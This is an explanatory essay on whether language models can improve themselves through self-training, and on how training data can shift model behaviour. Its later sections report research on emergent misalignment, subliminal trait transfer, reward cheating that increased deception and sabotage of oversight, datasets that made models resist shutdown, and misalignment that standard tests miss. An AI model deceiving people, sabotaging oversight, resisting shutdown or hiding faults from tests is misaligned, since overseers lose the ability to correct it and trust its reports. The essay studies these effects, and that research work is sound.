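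Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training on meaningless rewards switches the Qwen model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. On a test the model could not have seen, only accurate rewards gave stable gains.

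Neither explanation is generally accepted. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which the limits had a negligible effect and some models from other families also improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to differences in the prompts, because leaving out the usual request to put the final answer in a box can substantially change a Qwen model's starting score. It argues that with random rewards the limits mostly change how varied the model's output is and provide no information about the answers.

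In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model received random rewards for responding to strings of random tokens. The results depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper attributes this to the instruction bringing out useful habits, which some of the random updates then happen to strengthen. It proposes using such training to measure how much latent ability a model has.

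All this makes me cautious about the many self-training results that rest on older maths tests and a Qwen model. Those gains may come from the self-made data, from habits that almost any training would strengthen, or from remembered answers. Absolute Zero and R-Zero also improved Llama-based models, but by much less.

### Evidence for new ability

Yue and colleagues tested the training methods of early 2025, and they suggest that longer training and better exploration might overcome the limits they found. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it could then solve some kinds of problem that the original model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond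 its original abilities if the training problems come in a suitable order. Earlier game-playing systems such as AlphaZero played against themselves, with the rules of the game determining the winner, and learned strategies that nobody had taught them.

The dispute also depends on how many attempts a model can take and still count as able to do a task. With enough attempts, even a program that types at random would write a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 99 percent, it completes the task 82 percent of the time. The original model could already do every step, but it failed too often to be useful for the task.

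## Do the gains build on each other?

A model can become far more reliable at a 20-step task without getting better at improving itself. The classical argument depends on both kinds of improvement. Yudkowsky's improved memory algorithm, X+1, mattered because it would also help the AI make its next improvement. A model that trains itself on school maths gets better at school maths, but its next batch of training data may be no better than its last.

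### What a model can get better at

Self-training can improve a model at three levels:

- doing tasks, such as answering questions about a passage
- writing its own training data, which SEAL's outer loop was meant to teach
- designing the update procedure that turns data into new weights

Better data and better update procedures make the next round of training more effective. Skill at tasks helps only indirectly, such as when a model that answers better also judges answers better. This happened to a small extent with the self-rewarding Llama model.

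Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sort self-improving systems by which of five things they change: the weights, the training data, the objective, the architecture and the code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. Absolute Zero also changes the data, and self-rewarding models also change the objective, because they supply the scores. Programs that search for better network designs change the architecture. Only the fully recursive systems in the list change all five, and Weston and Foerster describe those as still theoretical.

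### Why the ratio between gains matters

Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises a model's ability by *g*, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. After *n* rounds the total gain is

g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If *r* is less than 1, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total gain stays below *g*/(1 − *r*) however long the process runs. If the first gain is 10 points and *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total stays below 20 points.

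| Ratio r | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | none |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | none |

If each round's gain is 0.9 times the previous one, the total after ten rounds is about two and a half times smaller than if the ratio were 1.1. After fifty rounds, the gains have almost stopped in the first case and become very large in the second. Most self-training experiments run for two to five rounds, which is too few to tell these cases apart. SEAL's original prompt gained 4.0 points in the first round and 3.3 in the second, a ratio of about 0.83. If that ratio held, the total gain would stay below 23 points, but a ratio computed from two numbers is weak evidence. Gains on a test marked out of 100 also have to shrink as scores approach the maximum, however much the model is improving.

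A constant ratio between gains is also a simplification. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit. It grows slowly, taking more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10.

If a model gets better at tasks but not at improving itself, *r* will probably be below 1, because each round applies the same methods to the remaining problems, which tend to be harder. To keep *r* near or above 1, the model has to find better methods about as fast as the easy gains run out.

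### Letting a model decide how to write its notes

In SEAL, people wrote the prompt that set the form of the self-edits, and changing that prompt helped as much as training the model did. A team at Carnegie Mellon University tried letting the model write the prompt instead in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, published in January 2026.

The team used Qwen3-8B, which is newer than SEAL's model and reasons before it answers. Before seeing any passage, the model wrote a template containing six training settings, such as the learning rate, and an instruction for turning a passage into training text. It then read each passage and followed its own instruction. In every round, it wrote five templates and used each three times on each of 50 passages, producing 750 self-edits. As in SEAL, a program tested each self-edit on a separate copy of the model. The program then fine-tuned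 the model on the two best templates for each passage and the text the model had written with them, so the model practised both writing templates and following them.

In one version, the model's only record of earlier templates was what training had left in its weights. In the other, it saw an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far, with their scores. The team started the archive with four entries based on SEAL's prompts. For comparison, the team trained the model with two of SEAL's fixed prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 200 new passages, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

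| Rounds of training | Fixed prompt: implications | Fixed prompt: rewrites | Own templates, no archive | Own templates, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

With the archive, the model's own templates clearly beat the request for implications after one round, but they never reached the 50.3 percent that the untrained model scored when people asked it to rewrite the passage. The model made almost no progress without the archive.

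The archive column begins at 4.4 percent because the model chose a learning rate so high that it badly damaged the copies. Similar failures during training entered the archive as bad examples, and the model then chose lower rates. Much of the 35-point gain in the first round therefore came from correcting that mistake. After that, the score rose once, by 5.6 points, and fell twice, by 7.4 and 1.2 points.

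The five templates in each round also became nearly identical. Their similarity, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap, rose from 0.81 to 0.98 with the archive and from 0.79 to about 0.92 without it. The model without the archive settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, which are poor preparation for factual questions. At one point it suggested comparisons like "X is like a gear in a machine". The model with the archive settled on rewriting the passage in several formats and then listing implications, a blend of the two best human-written prompts in the archive. None of its own templates scored high enough to replace those two.

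The team blames the training method, which makes the model imitate a few winning templates, and suggests rewarding templates for being new. In both settings where scores fell, the model's training text had also got shorter. The team guesses that the training gradually favoured short rewrites that left things out, because a long rewrite contains more facts but also more chances to get one wrong.

Some of the decline may come from this setup, since training with the rewrite prompt raised the score in the original SEAL experiment. The Carnegie Mellon team left the original passage out of the training text, used a model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, and kept some settings tuned for the older model. The program also discarded every copy after testing it, so no copy built on an earlier self-edit. The results show that a model can improve on a mediocre human recipe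 for its training data, but they give no sign that it gets steadily better at inventing recipes.

### Better update procedures

In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, the model could change some training settings but not the algorithm that used them. Other researchers have used AI to improve such algorithms. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* cites work by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, whose automated search found reinforcement-learning rules that outperformed ones designed by people. Ord (2026) gives two older examples in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A 2016 project used AI to find better optimisers for neural networks, and a 2022 project used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the core operation in every neural network.

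These discoveries resemble Yudkowsky's X+1 because many later training runs can use them. But none came from a language model that redesigned its own training, got better at redesigning it as a result, and then repeated the process.

Systems such as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are closer to a loop in which gains build on each other. A language model proposes changes to programs, a test scores them, and an archive keeps the good ones for the model to build on. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program being changed is the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. In both systems, however, the weights of the proposing model stay frozen, which may limit how good its proposals can get. A later system, ThetaEvolve, trains the proposing model during the search, using a reinforcement-learning method that people chose.

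### AI systems that help to build their successors

AI companies run a much wider loop than any of these experiments, and it doesn't require anyone to read the weights. Their models write training code, training data and practice tasks for the next model, and the company then trains new weights. Weston and Foerster describe self-written data and AI judges as standard building blocks of leading models.

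Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives some detailed figures for one company. The figures are self-reported and concern a product that Anthropic sells.

| Measure | Result | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, not their importance |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain |
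| Output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI | 4 times as much, according to the median of 130 research staff | Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with |
| How often Claude suggested a better next step than a researcher had taken | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Covers only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

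Of these, the speed-up test comes closest to measuring whether Claude can improve an update procedure. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, so Claude is far better than people at this task. But the program has to pass the same correctness checks, so the test measures faster training rather than a better way of learning.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

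In both cases Claude did well at a goal that people had set and a program could measure, which is also the kind of goal self-training works best on. It was less reliable at choosing what to do next. When Anthropic repeated the next-step comparison on 127 moments in which the researcher had made a good choice, the judge, another copy of Claude, preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time.

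The work left to people limits the overall speed, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI did 80 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go at most five times as fast. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. People can partly offset this by moving to the work that AI cannot do. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that if AI did 95 percent of the tasks, researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5 percent.

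Anthropic argues that progress will compound even if Claude never learns to choose research problems well, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to their own development but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds waste and repetition. Anthropic's figures cannot settle this, because they measure how much more work its staff get done, not how much faster Claude improves as a result.

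### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their basic model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Progress accelerates by itself if

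a + b · c > 1

where each letter gives the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent:

- *a* is the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements. It is low if the easy ideas have gone.
- *b* is the effect of AI capability on the rate of new improvements.
- *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that *a* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.8. If *b* is 0.5, the sum is 0.8 and growth slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and *b* rises to 1, the sum is 1.2 and growth accelerates. A bottleneck lowers *b*. For instance, if every idea needs a large experiment, smarter AI will not help much without more computers.

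Cunningham and colleagues compare the model with real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has actually added 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point would multiply research productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 at the 15 percent threshold.

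The economists conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. The 9 percent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers. If engineers overestimate that help, as Anthropic suspects its own staff do, the true figure is below 9 percent. The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. In a research note for the testing organisation METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

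Another of the nine, Basil Halperin, co-wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a world where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. This is compatible with the 9 percent result, which is for AI that helps human engineers rather than AI that has already taken over their research.

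AI could also get better at AI research without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. Self-improvement could then accelerate inside a company while its models became only slightly more useful to everyone else.

### How long each round takes

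A round of training can be slow, unlike an edit to a line of code. For the largest language models, the first stage of training alone takes months in big data centres. How fast gains build up therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it improves the model.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which AI researchers run on a fixed amount of hardware. At first the hardware can run one researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers, two researchers need three months to reach it. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

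Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, each three-quarters as long as the last. The formula for the series gives the total time:

2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

In the toy model, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If instead each gain were a fixed fraction of the previous gain, the total gain would be limited.

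Eth and Davidson measure diminishing returns by how many times AI software doubles in efficiency or capability when total research doubles. Progress speeds up if it doubles more than once. For image recognition, they cite a central estimate of 1.4 doublings, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their best guess for AI software overall was 1 to 4, which they lowered to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments. They put the chance of an explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that AI can do all the research, hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

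A value below 1 would still allow a lot of progress. If the value were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each later doubling would take 35 percent longer than the one before, but AI software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

The toy model leaves out the time it takes to train each new AI. Eth and Davidson reply that training runs could get shorter too. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training rather than to make the next model more capable.

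Ord doubts that the runs could keep getting shorter indefinitely. He calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time, and he proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to more than any limit. If every round takes at least a day, the generation times have no finite total, so growth stays finite however large each gain is. A system that doubles its ability every three months improves sixteenfold each year, and it will improve faster only if the gains per round get larger or the rounds get shorter.

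The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the opposite case in 1985, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on in two years. Because they now run twice as fast, they manage the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that make computer chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train large models takes months. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model can take seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so those gains would probably run out quickly.

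The self-training experiments fit this pattern. SEAL can train and test a copy in less than a minute, but its gains shrank within two rounds. The larger gains from one generation of commercial models to the next have come from much slower and more expensive training.

Ord expects that AI research would speed up as machines took over from people, grow at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time stopped falling, and eventually level off. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion. He also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm one or rule it out, because the outcome depends on how the feedback behaves later. The same limit applies to the 9 and 15 percent figures, although Cunningham and colleagues use them mainly to ask whether progress is now sustaining its own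 acceleration.

Progress could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers now make in a decade, leaving far less time to notice and fix problems.

### Improving together

Jason Weston, who worked on the self-rewarding Llama model, and Jakob Foerster propose that developers build AI specifically to do research with people, rather than aim to remove people from the process. They call this co-improvement. The AI would help to choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors, and developers would create tests of how well it collaborates, much as they already test how well AI writes code.

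Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement, in which people and AI do research together, to be faster than full automation, at least for now, because people and AI are good at different things. Major advances in AI have often combined new data with new methods. In image recognition, for example, people assembled the large ImageNet collection and built AlexNet, a neural network that could take advantage of it. Weston and Foerster think a capable AI research partner would help people find the next such combination sooner. They also think co-improvement would be safer because people could steer the work at every step, while an AI left to improve itself might pursue a goal that leaves out what people need.

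Anthropic's next-step comparison partly supports the claim that people and AI have different strengths. Claude often had a better idea when researchers had gone off course, but rarely when they had chosen well. However, Anthropic's trouble with code review shows that keeping people involved can also slow the work. Weston and Foerster report no experiment comparing the speed of the two approaches, and their speed argument will weaken if AI becomes better at choosing research problems. The safety argument does not depend on people being faster or more skilled.

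Weston and Foerster still expect co-improvement to lead eventually to a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Their proposal is mainly about who makes the decisions along the way. People could take part without understanding the weights, because they could read the proposed data and code and check the test results. The AI would have to work from the same information.

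## Can a model foresee what its own data will do to it?

A programmer who speeds up a search routine can usually work out which other parts of the program the change will affect. Training texts are as easy to read as code, but training on them changes billions of weights, and some of those changes affect behaviour that has nothing to do with the texts. In 2025 researchers reported two striking cases, and several teams have since tested how well people and models can predict such side effects.

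### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and did not warn the user about them. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model never did. The team called this emergent misalignment.

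*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two control datasets that did not have this effect. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure answers, but the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting them, such as testing a security scanner. The insecure code alone therefore does not explain the effect, and someone who read only the answers could not have distinguished this second control from the harmful dataset.

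Giordani also compared the gradients that the two versions of the insecure data produce in a Qwen coding model. Gradients from the same version tended to be similar, while gradients from different versions were often unrelated or opposed. But he first subtracted the average gradient, which alone can make two groups look opposed. So the comparison shows that the wording of the request changes the update, but not that the two versions push the weights in opposite directions.

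At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found it in fields far removed from code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for self-training, because subtle mistakes are probably the ones a model is most likely to miss when it checks its own data.

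A faulty reward can also make a model misaligned on unrelated questions, as happened when the OpenAI team trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks did not have this broad effect, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

Later replications differ on how robust the effect is. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four model families it compares, from GPT-4o to Qwen3.5. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, but describes it as brittle. A few good examples seemed to restore alignment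 almost at once, but most of that quick recovery disappeared when the researchers evened out the length of the responses.

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already knows from its earlier training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misaligned fine-tuning amplified internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. Artificially strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that the general solution is more stable and more efficient, which may be why training takes this route. This explanation came after the fact, and the same paper notes that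 experts had failed to predict emergent misalignment in a survey registered before the result was known.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Unlike the insecure code, the training data in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in July 2025, looks entirely harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves, say, cats, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program removes any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then names cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

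The effect mostly depends on teacher and student starting from the same or nearly the same weights. The toy model with two weights, which start at *u* = 2 and *v* = 0, shows why. Its logit for answering "A" is *u*·*v* on one question and −2·*v* on another. Training a copy, the teacher, to answer "A" to the first question raised *v* to 0.5, which also lowered its probability of answering "A" to the second from 0.5 to 0.27.

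A student starts with the original weights and trains only to match the teacher's 0.27 on the second question. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step moves *v* from 0 to about 0.23. The student's probability of A on the first question rises from 0.5 to 0.61, although its training data never included that question. If the student had started with *u* = −2, the same step would have lowered that probability to 0.39.

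Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers some loss L. If the student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs, the student's L will fall or stay the same, ignoring terms that vanish for small steps.

The proof is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of slopes that relates each output to each weight. The teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. Gradient descent then changes the student's weights by

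δ = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the two changes is

δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever inputs the training uses. Since the teacher moved in the direction that lowers L, the student's L cannot rise. If the two models start from different weights, the square becomes a product of two different tables of slopes, which can be negative.

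*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a network with extra outputs that its task doesn't use. A student network trained to copy only these outputs still improves at the task, even without any correct labels.

The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, which can be zero if the teacher's outputs do not reveal what changed. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that its guarantee covers only the first training step, while real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the overlap persists over later steps in a small image-recognition experiment.

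A model that trains on its own output meets the shared-start condition, because the writer and the learner have the same weights when training begins. If nothing else differs between them, there is no trait to pass on, and the pushes on the weights average to zero, as they do for any unfiltered sample of a model's own text. But developers often give the model one prompt when it writes data and another when it trains. An instruction to be flattering, for example, could leave traces in the data even if no sentence flatters anyone. The theorem covers a teacher whose weights have changed, not one with a special prompt, so it applies more directly when developers train an earlier copy of a model on text from a later one.

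In practice the channel is unreliable. Nief and colleagues tried to pass on a preference for wolves to a Qwen model that mentioned them in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. Training a LoRA add-on of rank 32 raised this to 50.4 percent when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as training, but only to 12.9 percent without that prompt. The effect was weaker at much lower and higher ranks and disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

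*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) similarly reports no effect in three open models after training all the weights. It also reports none with plain gradient descent, but a reliable effect with the Adam optimiser. The theorem is about plain gradient descent, so the push it guarantees may be too small to notice. However, fine-tuning often combines LoRA with Adam, and SEAL's inner loop also trains a LoRA.

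### Can anyone predict the side effects?

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for more. Its programs generated sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers, fine-tuned a small model on each and kept the sets that increased one of eight behaviours unrelated to their content, such as resisting shutdown or talking as if it were the nineteenth century. The search produced 6,575 datasets. A model trained on one of them apologises repeatedly when criticised.

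The team then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63 percent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 percent of the time, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets caused, so giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers' score. On the stricter task of naming the behaviour the search had targeted, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 percent and the researchers 21 percent, while guessing would have scored 12.5 percent.

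Most of the side effects do not depend on one particular set of weights, since 72 percent of the datasets had the same effect on five other models. The share was 84 percent for datasets whose effect every AI reader had predicted and 53 percent for those whose effect none had predicted. The effects that are hardest to predict from the text therefore seem to depend more on the model being trained.

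A model might know something about its own weights that helps it predict how training data will change it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting*, with more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase a failure such as deception or flattery. The scores below give the chance that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case where the failure increased as riskier than one where it did not, so random guessing scores 0.5.

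| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The model that will be trained | 0.448 |
| Best leading model without special training (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
| Open model fine-tuned on the results of earlier training runs | 0.682 |
| A formula that combines four signals | 0.801 |

The models did slightly worse than chance at forecasting their own training. They were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may be poor at forecasting in general. Still, the result is no evidence that a model has useful inside knowledge of how training will change its weights.

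The formula does not need such knowledge. It works more like a doctor drawing on experience with similar patients. An AI agent reads the dataset and rates how consistently it encourages a particular failure and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind. The formula also uses how common the failure was in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it. In practice, it relies almost entirely on the rating for general misbehaviour.

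Models are better at predicting how well training will go. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the settings, the code and the first fifth of a training run, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.66 on loss curves, slightly ahead of the best curve-fitting program at 0.62. On noisier reward curves, the best model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.13. In one set of runs where a change to the code took effect only later, two models used a description of the change to rank all 36 pairs of runs correctly. None of the methods reliably predicted which runs would fail.

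### What models know about their training afterwards

Models can sometimes describe what training has done to them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, using data that never described the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as bold and risk-seeking. Other models trained to write insecure code could report that their code was insecure.

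A later study, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), compared 15 models, some original, some misaligned by fine-tuning, and some then trained further to repair the misalignment. The models that stated more harmful intentions also gave more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.90. However, the link is not dependable. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) distinguishes models whose self-descriptions match their harmful behaviour from "inverted-persona" models, whose self-descriptions do not.

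This kind of self-knowledge comes after the update, so a model could use it to report a change but not to choose its data beforehand. Training might teach a model to predict the change. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that such training, which is also an update, changes the behaviour the model is learning to predict, and that the improvement is narrow. A model that has learned to describe its earlier behaviour accurately may therefore be worse at describing its behaviour after the training.

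### Reading activations to choose data

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used what they called persona vectors to show that partial access to a model's inner workings can help predict what training data will do to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reference work on training language models, explains that the method starts from a description of a trait, such as flattery. A program collects activations when the model shows the trait and when it does not, then subtracts the second average from the first. The resulting vector is a direction in the space of activations. Moving the activations along it strengthens the trait, and moving them the other way weakens it.

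The same vector can help to screen training data. For a question *x* with a training answer *y*, the program also has the model write its own answer *y*′, then computes

expected shift = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

where *a* stands for the average activations over an answer and *v* is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. A large positive result means that the data shows more of the trait than the model's own answers do, so training on it will probably strengthen the trait. Anthropic's team found that this score predicted changes in character after fine-tuning. It also flagged examples in real conversations that an AI judge had missed when reading the text.

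The score averages zero if the model wrote both *y* and *y*′ under the same conditions and nothing selected among the answers. A nonzero average comes from the writing prompt or the selection. So before anyone runs the training, the score could measure how far a self-training recipe would move the model from its current character.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used activations in a different way. They averaged a model's activations over the training data, added the average to its activations while it answered test questions, and used the answers as a forecast. The data looked harmless but made the model favour a particular animal, place or politician. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named the favourite:

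| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Searching the data for keywords or asking GPT-4o to read it revealed nothing. Forecasts from the activations had the right direction in three of four cases, but they greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and were completely wrong for New York. The team also tried a range of strengths for adding the average and kept the one that gave the best result, so the good forecasts may partly reflect hindsight.

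Both methods use information about the model that is not in the text, because activations depend on the weights. Neither method shows what an individual weight does, but even this limited information improves the choice of data. In self-training, partial understanding is more like an aid that makes a working process less wasteful and less risky. Under the opacity objection, understanding would be a requirement for any self-improvement. The model itself does not need this partial understanding, since a separate program can compute the scores and reject the data.

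### Training a copy and testing it

The alternative to predicting what the data will do is to train a copy on it, test the copy, and keep or discard it. SEAL does this with every self-edit, and the tests can reveal side effects that nobody could have predicted or can explain. Emergent misalignment would have been easy to catch this way. If a model gives a bad answer one time in five, a sample of ten answers has about an 89 percent chance of including at least one bad answer. Tests also catch forgetting, damage from a bad learning rate, and any other large change in what they measure.

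It is hard to know what to measure. Before 2025, few people would have thought to ask a model about ruling the world after training it on Python code. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset for business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset made the model more dishonest, but this was discovered only after Anthropic had released the model.

Some side effects appear only in certain situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. In standard tests, the DeepSeek version looked aligned regardless of how much insecure code was in the mixture. When the test began with a system prompt about coding, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code rose. A test without the right system prompt would also have missed most of the Qwen model's new preference for wolves.

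This also makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. The OpenAI team found that training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on its test questions. If a program retrained a faulty copy until it passed the same test, it might remove the problem or only hide it from that test.

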